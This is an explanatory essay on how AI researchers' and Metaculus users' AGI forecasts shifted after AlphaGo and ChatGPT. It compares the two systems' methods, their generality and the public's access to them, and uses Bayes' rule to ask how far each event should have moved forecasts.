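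| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 |
| Mid-April 2022 | 2033 |
| Later in 2022 | 2029 |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 |
| 24 March 2023 | A little over two years away |

The median AGI forecast fell sharply in April 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) that it had drifted around the 2040s for about a year, then dropped to 2033 within a week. He connected the drop to DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla, but cautioned against making too much of it because the median had also been at 2033 in 2020. One commenter wondered whether it had risen in between because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4, then fallen because people saw PaLM as the equivalent.

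The median forecast kept falling before ChatGPT came out. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post written the day after Alexander's post, later had 2029 added to its title as an update. *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), posted on the same blog nine days after ChatGPT's release, gave a date of 30 October 2027. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* then reported a forecast of January 2026, compared with October 2042 about a year earlier.

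The forecast date moved about 17 years earlier over that year. Nine or ten of those years came off in April 2022, and the reading of 2029 accounts for about four more. That leaves three or four years for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and everything else over the following months. A LessWrong reader made the same point in March 2023 in the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, describing a very steep change in early 2022 and a fairly flat line since. Another reader thought the line had started to bend in December 2021, before any of the models that people usually credit for the change.

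There is even less sign of a ChatGPT effect on forecasts for fully general AI. Five months before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first…* (2020) resolved at June 2030. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported a community median about ten years away in March 2023, ten days after GPT-4 came out. Because the first forecast came from a small group of top forecasters and the second from the whole community, the later date doesn't show that ChatGPT pushed expectations back, but the two forecasts don't suggest that it brought them forward either.

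Metaculus medians can shift for poor reasons. On a question with 300 forecasters, about 17 new forecasts may be enough to shift the median substantially, and the people who rush to update after a striking announcement may not be typical. Still, Metaculus users and the researchers changed their forecasts at different times. After the results of spring 2022, the Metaculus median shifted by about ten years, while the researchers' forecasts hardly changed. Over the following year, the researchers' forecasts shifted by 13 years and the Metaculus median by much less. One plausible explanation is that Metaculus users were already watching language models closely, whereas many researchers worked on other things and only took notice when ChatGPT became famous. In the 2023 survey, only about 10 per cent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human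 machines.

### Individuals who changed their minds, and some who did not

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, made the best-known change of forecast. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Days later he wrote on Twitter that he now expected them in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence.

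Hinton's reasons were mostly about large language models in general. He told *MIT Technology Review* that these models have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, which suggested they might have a better way of learning. Copies of a model can also share what each has learned, which people cannot do. He told *Wired* that he was astonished when PaLM explained why a joke was funny, because he had long said it would take many years for AI to do that. PaLM, one of the systems that impressed him most, predated ChatGPT, and Hinton had access to it before Google released it to the public. His change of mind is therefore weak evidence for ChatGPT's influence, although the attention it received in 2023 probably owed a lot to ChatGPT.

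The software designer Andy Matuschak writes in his notes that timelines shortened dramatically in 2022–2023, and he gives a reason more directly tied to products that people could use. He calls GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because, he argues, it does at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. His definition of AGI is much looser than HLMI, and by his definition AGI has already arrived.

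Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT was well put together but not particularly innovative, since it relied on techniques that several laboratories already had. The following month he called large language models an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI. He thought that a system trained on text would lack an understanding of the physical world and an ability to plan, so a better chatbot would do little to answer his objection. He had set out an alternative design in June 2022. LeCun and Hinton disagreed largely about whether language models were the right kind of system, and much less about how good they had become.

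Some people outside the laboratories were equally unmoved. Leong had wondered if the new forecasts were the "fire alarm" for AGI. In a March 2023 reply, a commenter called titotal predicted that there would be no AGI in the next ten years. He expected a bubble as companies found new uses for deep learning.

### Where forecasts stand in 2026

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the summary "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, researchers now gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 and full automation a 50% chance by 2098. Those dates were 18 and 74 years away, so the wait was a quarter shorter than in the 2023 survey for HLMI and a fifth shorter for full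 automation. The shift toward earlier forecasts in 2023 had therefore lasted until at least December 2024 and continued, though more slowly.

The response rate fell from 15 to 10 per cent. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the models of 2025 and 2026.

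Researchers also disagree a lot, which the headline year doesn't show. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the earlier surveys and recommended quoting a range. Combining the questions about tasks and occupations, he got a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. By that estimate, 2047 is close to the early end of the range researchers expected in 2023.

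The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a later date. In April and May, the institute asked experts when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast was 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, said 2047.

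Because that forecast is conditional, the experts were giving roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), and their unconditional 50 per cent year would be later. This is approximate because the two medians can come from different people. The same experts expected much faster progress on programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts evidently see a large gap between reliable day-long programming and outperforming leading professionals in every office job.

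Metaculus users expect general AI sooner, but they are forecasting a different thing.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | What has to arrive | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
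| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system that passes a set of tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system that passes an easier set of tests | August 2028 |

Alexander's own forecast is close to Metaculus's forecast for general AI. In *My AI Opinions* he defines AGI as AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge work jobs and gives a 50 per cent chance that it will arrive by 2034. He relies mainly on measurements showing that the length of tasks AI can complete is steadily increasing, and he thinks AI's main remaining problems are confusion, hallucination and a weak grasp of its situation.

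In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 22 per cent thought AGI had already arrived and another 24 per cent expected it within two years, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a far lower bar than HLMI. Yet 52 per cent thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small, and too different from the others, to show a trend.

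The Metaculus median forecast for the arrival of general AI was almost the same in July 2026 as in March 2023, just after GPT-4's release, despite more than three years of new models. It was about 2033 in March 2023, 2031 in December 2024, July 2033 in June 2025, April 2033 in February 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the question, and October 2032 in July 2026. The expected wait fell from about ten years to six over that period.

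Metaculus forecasts for weakly general AI have moved later. The forecast on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised…* was December 2026 in December 2024, when the question had 1,554 forecasters; February 2027 in June 2025; and August 2028 in July 2026. Metaculus users put it about two years away each time, as they had in March 2023. Part of the delay may come from the question's rules, which require someone to run the tests on a single system and announce the result. AI may have gained the individual skills well before anyone does that.

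## Generality: what each system could do

AlphaGo played Go better than almost anyone alive and could do nothing else. ChatGPT would attempt nearly any task a person could put into words, though it made many mistakes. That difference gave researchers a good reason to predict AGI sooner after ChatGPT and only a weak one after AlphaGo. The difference is less helpful in explaining when their forecasts changed, because language models were already fairly general two years before ChatGPT came out.

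### How AlphaGo chose a move

In principle, a computer could play perfect Go by examining every way the game might continue. If a player has about *b* legal moves each turn and a game lasts about *d* turns, there are roughly *b<sup>d</sup>* possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gave *b* as about 250 and *d* as about 150. That makes about 10<sup>360</sup> games, compared with about 10<sup>123</sup> for chess. AlphaGo therefore examined only the more promising moves at each turn and estimated who was winning from positions partway through the game.

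The policy network proposed moves by taking in the board as a 19 by 19 image and giving a probability for every legal move. DeepMind first trained it to predict the move played in each of 30 million positions from games between people on an online Go server. It predicted the move correctly in 57 per cent of positions it had not seen, compared with 44 per cent for the best network from any other group.

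DeepMind then copied this network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that simulated 100,000 continuations for each move.

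AlphaGo's value network estimated who was winning. At first DeepMind trained it on human games, but it memorised their results. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same winner, so the network could match a position to its game without learning to evaluate it. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the improved policy network had played against itself. After the value network was trained on these, its error was almost the same on the training positions (0.226) as on new ones (0.234).

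During a game, AlphaGo combined the two networks through a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which earlier Go programs already used. It repeated these steps thousands of times for each move:

1. Starting from the current position *s*, the program followed a line of play, at each turn choosing the move *a* with the highest value of *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*). *Q* is the average result so far of the lines that included that move. The bonus *u* is proportional to *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)), where *P* is the probability from the policy network and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried the move.
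2. On reaching a position at the edge of what it had explored, the program used the policy network to get probabilities for the next moves.
3. It scored that position in two ways. The value network gave an estimate *v*, and a much faster but cruder move predictor played the game out to a result *z*. The score was (1 − *λ*)*v* + *λz*, and an equal mix (*λ* = 0.5) worked best.
4. It added the score to the average for every move along the line, then started again.

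The bonus made AlphaGo's search begin with moves that a strong human would consider, then shift towards moves that were turning out well. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often. The original policy network, which imitated people, worked better in this search than the stronger copy. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a more varied set of good moves, while the copy had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

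AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of the second game against Lee Sedol, shows what the search added. Dean (2026), a computer scientist who teaches the method at Cornell, writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it. The policy network estimated the chance of a human choosing it at about 1 in 10,000, so without the search, AlphaGo would almost certainly have played something else.

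AlphaGo took in Go positions and produced moves and estimates of who was winning. It could not explain move 37 to the commentators, and its engineers had to look up the probability it had assigned to the move. For the same design to play chess, DeepMind would have had to supply the rules of chess and train new networks.

### How ChatGPT produces an answer

A language model also starts by imitating people. During training, the network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the word that actually follows. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words.) For a text *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>, …, the aim is to make this sum as large as possible:

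log *p*(*w*<sub>1</sub>) + log *p*(*w*<sub>2</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>) + log *p*(*w*<sub>3</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>) + …

To write, the model chooses a next word using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Training a language model to predict the next word is very close to how DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict moves. Chris Maddison, who worked on the original AlphaGo, says in VietNamNet's *10 năm AlphaGo* ("Ten years of AlphaGo") that today's language models differ from it in some ways but rest on the same core technology, neural networks. The biggest difference is the training material. Records of Go games contain only Go, whereas a large body of text includes recipes, legal arguments, computer code and much else, and a network will predict that text better if it learns something about each subject.

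A model with only this training continues a text, which is often different from answering a question. When it released ChatGPT, OpenAI described two further stages. First, people wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these conversations. Then people ranked several of the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict the rankings. It used this network to score new answers and adjusted the chatbot towards those that scored well.

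The last stage of ChatGPT's training is reinforcement learning, the same broad method as AlphaGo's self-play, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A game of Go has a definite winner, but ChatGPT's rewards are based on people's opinions of its answers, and a person may prefer a confident answer that is wrong. AlphaGo could also play and score as many games as DeepMind's computers could run, and there is no similar way to score essays.

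*Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal*, in The New Atlantis, reports that the version of ChatGPT available in 2023 could answer the plain English question "How tall was the president when JFK was born?" The right answer is 5 feet 11 inches, the height of Woodrow Wilson. The writer used to work on Cyc, a decades-long project to enter human knowledge into a computer by hand. He recalls that search engines in his Cyc days usually answered 49 feet, the elevation of Kennedy's birthplace, Brookline, Massachusetts. Cyc could work out the right answer, but only after someone translated the question into its logical language, and the company says the system took 2,000 person-years to build.

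ChatGPT could answer questions about presidents without having been built for that task. The same trained network could write a sonnet, explain how to apply for an American green card, or do both at once in 1990s teenage slang. It also contradicted itself and produced bibliographies of nonexistent works. At its release it handled only text, so it could not interpret photographs or do physical tasks such as folding laundry.

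ChatGPT was also bad at board games. IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess* describes one heavy defeat. In it, IBM engineer Chris Hay explains that chess is a search problem, while language models work from learned correlations between words. ChatGPT had no equivalent of AlphaGo's four-step search, so it could lose to a 1970s program even though it could discuss chess strategy.

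### General methods and general systems

In his March 2016 essay, Brundage distinguished general methods from general systems. Hassabis had argued that AlphaGo represented broader progress than Deep Blue because DeepMind had used general-purpose techniques. Brundage partly agreed. Researchers had applied similar techniques to Atari games, robots and dialogue with little adjustment, although AlphaGo's search still included some features that people had designed for Go. But he thought all this work showed progress on "general approaches for building narrow systems". A general system would need more, including *transfer learning*, the ability to use what it has learned from one task in another. He wrote that research on transfer learning had not yet produced a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo.

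He also said people should think more highly of the methods if a program played as well as AlphaGo after learning only from self-play, or if programs using the same kinds of network reached superhuman play in other games. DeepMind achieved both within two years.

| System | Year | What people supplied | What one trained system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2016 | Human games, the rules, some Go features | Go |
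| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | The rules | Go |
| AlphaZero | 2018 | The rules | Go, chess or shogi (Japanese chess) |
| MuZero | 2020 | A game to practise on | One board game or one Atari game |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | Text, sample conversations, ratings | Many tasks in words |

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero used the same procedure for chess and shogi as well. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond*, an anniversary post for DeepMind, that AlphaZero mastered chess in hours and beat the best specialised programs of the time. MuZero could plan its moves without being given the rules. It learned from practice to predict what mattered about the results of its moves, then searched through those predictions.

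Hassabis writes that AlphaZero taught itself to master "any 2-player perfect information game", meaning one in which both players can see everything. This is true of the method but not of any single program. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that had mastered chess could not play shogi. By Brundage's standard, AlphaGo's successors were strong evidence that the methods were general but almost no evidence of a general system.

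The methods were also useful outside games, though each system still did only one job. Dean reports that MuZero's approach improved video compression at YouTube by about 4 per cent and the use of memory on chips by a similar amount. More specialised versions of AlphaGo's approach improved chip layouts and methods for multiplying matrices and sorting data by 5 to 30 per cent.

Hassabis and Dean differ on how far AlphaGo's influence extends. Hassabis presents AlphaGo's success as leading to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize, and to AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer code. Dean thinks neither system draws on AlphaGo's ideas, despite their names. Both may be right, since Hassabis is partly describing what gave DeepMind the confidence to take on scientific problems. Dean's narrower account is more useful for judging how general AlphaGo's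 methods were.

Both ChatGPT and the method behind it were general. A user could change the task by typing a different request, without anyone having to train a new network. In 2016, Brundage had wondered whether people should be surprised if Google soon announced an assistant with a very good command of language, trained on the company's enormous stores of data. He found the question difficult to answer. He had described fairly well what AlphaGo lacked, though he did not predict ChatGPT.

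### How far a forecast should move

Evidence should move a forecast only as far as that evidence is likelier if AGI is near than if it is far. Suppose "near" means within twenty years and "far" means anything later or never. After an event *E*, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(near | *E*) = P(near) × P(*E* | near) / [P(near) × P(*E* | near) + P(far) × P(*E* | far)]

The numbers in the following example are invented. A forecaster starts with a 20 per cent probability that AGI is near.

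| Event | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if AGI is far | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program beats the best Go players | 0.9 | 0.7 | 24% |
| One system handles many unrelated tasks | 0.5 | 0.1 | 56% |

For Go, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the result is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.56), or about 0.24. For the system with many skills, it is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.08), or about 0.56.

A program that wins at Go is very likely if AGI is near, but also quite likely if AGI is far off, because computers had already mastered checkers and chess without becoming much good at anything else. A system that handles many unrelated tasks is less likely than a Go win in either case. It is stronger evidence that AGI is near because it would be especially unlikely if AGI were far off and each new skill still required a new program.

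The forecast depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is about 1.3 for Go and 5 for the system with many skills. If both Go probabilities were ten times smaller, at 0.09 and 0.07, the win would be a huge surprise, but the forecast would still rise only to 24 per cent. This is why AlphaGo could shock people who knew computer Go well yet give them little reason to change their minds about AGI. The same applies to single language tasks. Researchers in 2016 already expected AI to write a good school essay within about ten years, so an essay from a program that could write nothing else should not have changed their forecasts much.

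People can reasonably disagree about the ratios. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo had won by capturing something basic about human intuition, and he would presumably have considered such a win much less likely if AGI were far off. If we lower the probability of the Go win in that case from 0.7 to 0.3, the win moves the forecast from 20 to 43 per cent. Someone who thinks a system could easily be broad without being close to AGI might instead raise the probability of a many-skilled system when AGI is far off from 0.1 to 0.3, and the forecast would then reach only 29 per cent. The example cannot settle which ratios are right, but it shows that the disagreement is about how likely each system would be if AGI were far off.

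The argument from generality also describes how people should update their expectations, but they may change their minds for worse reasons. The researchers in the 2023 survey did not explain how they reached their forecasts. Those forecasts fit the argument, but they would also fit a field that had simply become excited.

### Breadth without depth

A sceptic might say that ChatGPT was never general in the sense that matters. It could write something plausible on almost any subject, but it couldn't replace a librarian because it invented sources, and the chess defeat suggests that it lacked any real ability to plan. Perhaps a very large store of text makes shallow competence easy in every subject without bringing real competence any closer. If so, the ratio for ChatGPT should be well below 5.

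This is a serious objection, and the errors should lower the ratio somewhat. But earlier AI lacked even shallow competence across unrelated subjects. The New Atlantis essay is helpful here because its author had reason to be sceptical. As a student in the 2000s, he used neural networks to match textbooks to their Amazon listings, and found that fixing one set of false matches created three more. He could not imagine that adding more artificial neurons would lead to anything grand. He concedes that ChatGPT is better at bluffing than at telling the truth, but points out that no earlier system could bluff convincingly about so many things.

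The errors also became less of a problem as the models improved. According to the New Atlantis essay, GPT-4 scored in the 80th or 90th percentile on nearly every major standardised academic test. Exam scores probably overstate what language models can do, because so much of their training text resembles exam questions. Even so, OpenAI improved many skills at once by training a better general model, without having to fix each skill separately. That is hard to explain if the models' apparent breadth came only from their writing style.

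A general system can also make up for a weakness by using a narrow system. In the Seoul demonstration of March 2026, the AI agents that built a Go program for Lee Sedol found an open-source Go engine and built the rest around it, rather than working out how to play Go themselves, according to The Korea Herald. Hassabis expects future general systems to work this way, for example by calling on AlphaFold when they need a protein's structure. Being bad at chess matters less if a system can find and run a chess program. This reply relies on later evidence, though, and a forecaster in December 2022 would have had to guess that this would happen.

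### AlphaGo's methods in reasoning models

The opposite criticism is that people underrated AlphaGo. *Reasoning models*, which became common after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, are language models that write out many intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. This training makes the models more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. It is closer to AlphaGo's self-play than ChatGPT's original training was, because the reward depends on a definite result. If AlphaGo's methods were half of what later systems needed, its 2016 win was stronger evidence about the future of AI than it seemed.

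People from DeepMind made this case at the tenth anniversary. Hassabis writes that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's main language model, use some techniques developed for AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He calls AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. In 2024, AlphaProof and another DeepMind system together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. (VietNamNet credits AlphaProof with gold.) In 2025, a version of Gemini called Deep Think reached gold with an approach Hassabis describes as "inspired by AlphaGo".

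"Inspired by" and "some of the techniques" are vague, and Hassabis does not specify which techniques Gemini uses. He also runs the company that built both AlphaGo and Gemini, so he has an interest in linking them. ITPro's *A definitive preview of the AI era* says in its headline that AlphaGo paved the way for generative AI, but the evidence directly below is Google's own phrase about Gemini.

Thore Graepel, another senior author on the AlphaGo paper, thinks language models still lack the most important part of AlphaGo. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) ("AlphaGo core author: ten years on, LLMs still haven't learned the essence of that game's 'divine move'") summarises an essay in which he argues that language models do not reason. In his view, move 37 came from a search that overrode the policy network's first guess. A reasoning model produces its written steps by the same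 next-word prediction as its answer, so he thinks the steps only extend the first guess. AlphaGo kept an explicit record of the lines it had considered and its estimate of each. Graepel says that language models have no such record that anyone can inspect, do not separate knowledge from how it is used, and often make up their explanations afterwards.

David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor in Toronto, replied that all three complaints apply to people, and asked whether he himself could reason by that standard. Graepel answered that people reason badly on their own, better with pen and paper, and really well only when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud then suggested that language models might need only similar tools, and asked if Graepel planned to build them. Graepel has left DeepMind to start a company that will work on machine reasoning. He and Hassabis therefore both have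 a commercial interest in this debate, but their interests favor different conclusions. They agree that AlphaGo's search will matter for AGI and disagree mainly about how much of it current models already have.

Some people doubt that search is what language models lack. *Reasoning is not search*, a forum post from when OpenAI's work on reasoning was still mostly a rumour, describes a common hope that adding AlphaGo's kind of search to language models would let them reason through hard problems and surpass people. It uses a chess combination to argue that human reasoning works differently from the search in programs like AlphaGo. If that is right, the success of reasoning models may have little to do with how AlphaGo found move 37.

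Learning from a checkable result seems to be the part of AlphaGo's approach that most clearly returned. Tree search returned in AlphaProof, but less clearly elsewhere. Only some of the credit for the first part belongs to AlphaGo. Dean stresses that DeepMind built AlphaGo from fairly standard pieces, and the rule it used to learn from self-play dates from 1992. Researchers would very likely have applied reinforcement learning to language models even if Lee had won. AlphaGo's contribution was to show how well these pieces worked together when a company used enough computing power.

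In the invented example, this might justify lowering from 0.7 to 0.5 the probability of a Go win in a world where AGI is far off, which would take the forecast to 31 per cent. To match the 56 per cent for the system with many skills, we would have to lower that probability to 0.18, which is hard to defend given what happened with chess. People who dismissed AlphaGo as a game-playing program probably underrated its methods. But a reasoning model's breadth comes from its training on text, and in March 2016 nobody could be confident that such a model would exist for AlphaGo's methods to improve.

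### GPT-3 had much of the same generality

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in mid-2020. It could already handle many unrelated tasks, including translating, answering questions, writing passable articles and producing some code, often after seeing only a few examples of what the user wanted. The public barely noticed it, which suggests that generality alone was not enough to create a Sputnik moment.

Researchers' forecasts hardly moved either, although by the 2022 survey they had had two years to learn about GPT-3. GPT-3 was less reliable than ChatGPT and harder to use, so some researchers may have looked at it and reasonably discounted it. Others had probably never tried it and would have got two and a half years of evidence at once from ChatGPT. In the example with Bayes' rule, a forecaster who had already moved from 20 to 56 per cent because of GPT-3 should not multiply by the same ratio again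 for ChatGPT, since most of what ChatGPT could do followed from what GPT-3 had shown, but one who had ignored GPT-3 still had the whole adjustment to make.

The Metaculus forecasts only partly fit this. The small shift after ChatGPT is what we would expect from people who had already updated their expectations, but the median forecast for weakly general AI had moved 15 years further into the future in the year or so after GPT-3 came out. So even attentive forecasters either did not see GPT-3 as a sign that general AI was close or soon stopped seeing it that way.

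Generality can explain why people had more to learn from a language model than from a Go program, but not why so many of them learned it in the winter of 2022–23. The underlying technology was only modestly better than what OpenAI had been selling to software developers for two years.

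## Direct access: watching a match and using a chatbot

People who watched AlphaGo in March 2016 saw a program do one thing, play Go, and most of them needed an expert to tell them how well it was playing. People who used ChatGPT could give it their own tasks and judge the answers themselves. This difference probably helps explain why ChatGPT caused a shock when GPT-3, which was already fairly general, had not. The evidence is mostly circumstantial, though, because hardly anyone has tested whether using a chatbot changes what people believe about AI.

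### Move 37 and its audience

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo, playing Black, placed a stone diagonally next to a white one, on the fifth line from the right edge. Go players call this a shoulder hit, and they usually play it closer to the edge, because a stone that far in lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side. Michael Redmond, the professional player commentating in English, called the move "creative" and "unique". Lee Sedol took an unusually long time to answer it.

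A viewer who didn't play Go saw only another black stone on the board, and had to take Redmond's word that it was remarkable. Professionals also had trouble judging the game. Hassabis said that AlphaGo had rated its chances of winning as high from about the middle of the game, when the commentators still could not tell who was ahead. Some of its later moves looked like mistakes because it maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points.

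Anyone could understand the final score, and it was better evidence of AlphaGo's skill at Go than a user's impression could be of a chatbot's abilities. But DeepMind had chosen the task, and viewers couldn't give AlphaGo a position of their own, let alone ask it to do something else.

A good answer is better evidence of a strong system when the user chooses the task, because companies naturally demonstrate what works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak system handles one request in ten well and a strong system handles eight in ten. If a company tries ten requests and shows the best answer, the weak system will produce at least one good answer 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) and the strong system almost always will, so the strong system is only about 1.5 times as likely to produce an impressive demonstration. If a user tries a single request of her own, the strong system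 is eight times as likely to answer it well.

But many people first saw ChatGPT in other people's screenshots, which have the same bias as a company's demonstration. In Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman recalled that these screenshots filled his Twitter feed in the days after the release. Unlike viewers of a demonstration, though, anyone who doubted a screenshot could try the same request themselves.

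### How many people used ChatGPT

OpenAI's staff did not expect a large audience. Willison (2023), a software developer and blogger, quotes a press account of an employee betting pool in which the highest guess was 100,000 users in the first week. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tweeted that ChatGPT had reached 1 million users within five days. That is the company's own figure, and it presumably includes people who tried the chatbot only once.

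The Swiss bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), UBS cited data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, showing about 13 million unique visitors a day on average that month. *The A.I. revolution is here* (Bove, 2023) reports that, according to UBS, TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million monthly users and Instagram took about two and a half years.

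The UBS estimate is rough. Similarweb's own post, Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, includes a disclaimer that the company's data include estimates and extrapolations. Converting daily visitors to monthly users also requires knowing how often people came back. Thirteen million visitors a day for 31 days makes about 400 million, counting each person once for every day they visited. That gives 100 million users if the average person visited on four days and 50 million if the average was eight, though even the lower figure would have been extremely fast growth for two months.

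*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, cites a figure of about 700 million weekly users by mid-2025. OpenAI put the number at 1.2 billion in September 2026. Outsiders cannot easily check these company counts, and both are too late to explain why researchers had changed their forecasts by October 2023.

ChatGPT's early audience was similar in size to AlphaGo's. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users in its first month, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January*. Google claimed about 60 million online viewers for the Lee Sedol match in China alone. Audience size alone therefore does not explain why ChatGPT changed expectations about AGI so much more.

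### GPT-3 as a comparison

GPT-3 is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because OpenAI built ChatGPT from a later model in the same family. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to outsiders on 11 June 2020 through an API (application programming interface), which let developers connect the model to their own software (OpenAI, 2020). People had to join a waiting list for access until 18 November 2021, a year and twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2021).

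So for a year any developer in a supported country could sign up and start using GPT-3, and there was no public shock. Ending the waiting list was evidently not enough. Several other things changed before or with ChatGPT:

| | GPT-3, June 2020 | GPT-3, November 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Approved applicants | Developers in supported countries | Members of the public who signed up |
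| Price | Free for two months, then paid | Paid | Free |
| What the user did | Wrote text for the model to continue | Wrote text or an instruction | Held a conversation |
| Training to follow instructions | No | In some versions | Yes, with added training on conversations |

The underlying model had also improved, but mostly before ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI do what its users want, told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman said ChatGPT's scores on standard benchmarks were not substantially different from earlier models', but it was "more accessible and usable".

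Training on conversations did make a difference users would notice. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) compared ChatGPT with InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions, by asking both about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506, then offered to describe what he might have thought of the modern country. OpenAI picked the example, so it probably favors ChatGPT. Still, someone who tried both models might reasonably have preferred ChatGPT, so the comparison with GPT-3 does not isolate the effect of access.

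OpenAI's rules also shaped what the public saw of GPT-3. In 2020 the company reviewed applications before they could go live, and it considered them especially easy to misuse if they let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications used the model by March 2021, for purposes such as search and text completion. Someone who used one of these products might have seen GPT-3 do a single job and had no reason to think it was a fairly general system.

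Some developers had an experience close to using ChatGPT before it was released. According to Fast Company Middle East, Altman recalled that OpenAI had watched them enjoy talking to the model on the API's test page and decided to build a demonstration around that. He has also said that the company kept urging developers to build a chat product and was surprised that nobody quite did. OpenAI's early restrictions probably made this harder.

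ChatGPT's timing may have mattered too. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022, then changed its mind in November, after its alternatives had failed to catch on internally and tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a wave of interest in AI. A free chatbot released in 2021 would have been worse, and the public might have been less receptive to it.

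The free price and chat format seem to be the differences between the two releases that mattered most to the public, because neither required any knowledge of programming. Models trained to follow instructions were already available through the API and had not caused a shock. But that training may have been essential in combination with the free price and chat format, since a free website that merely continued the user's text would have confused most people.

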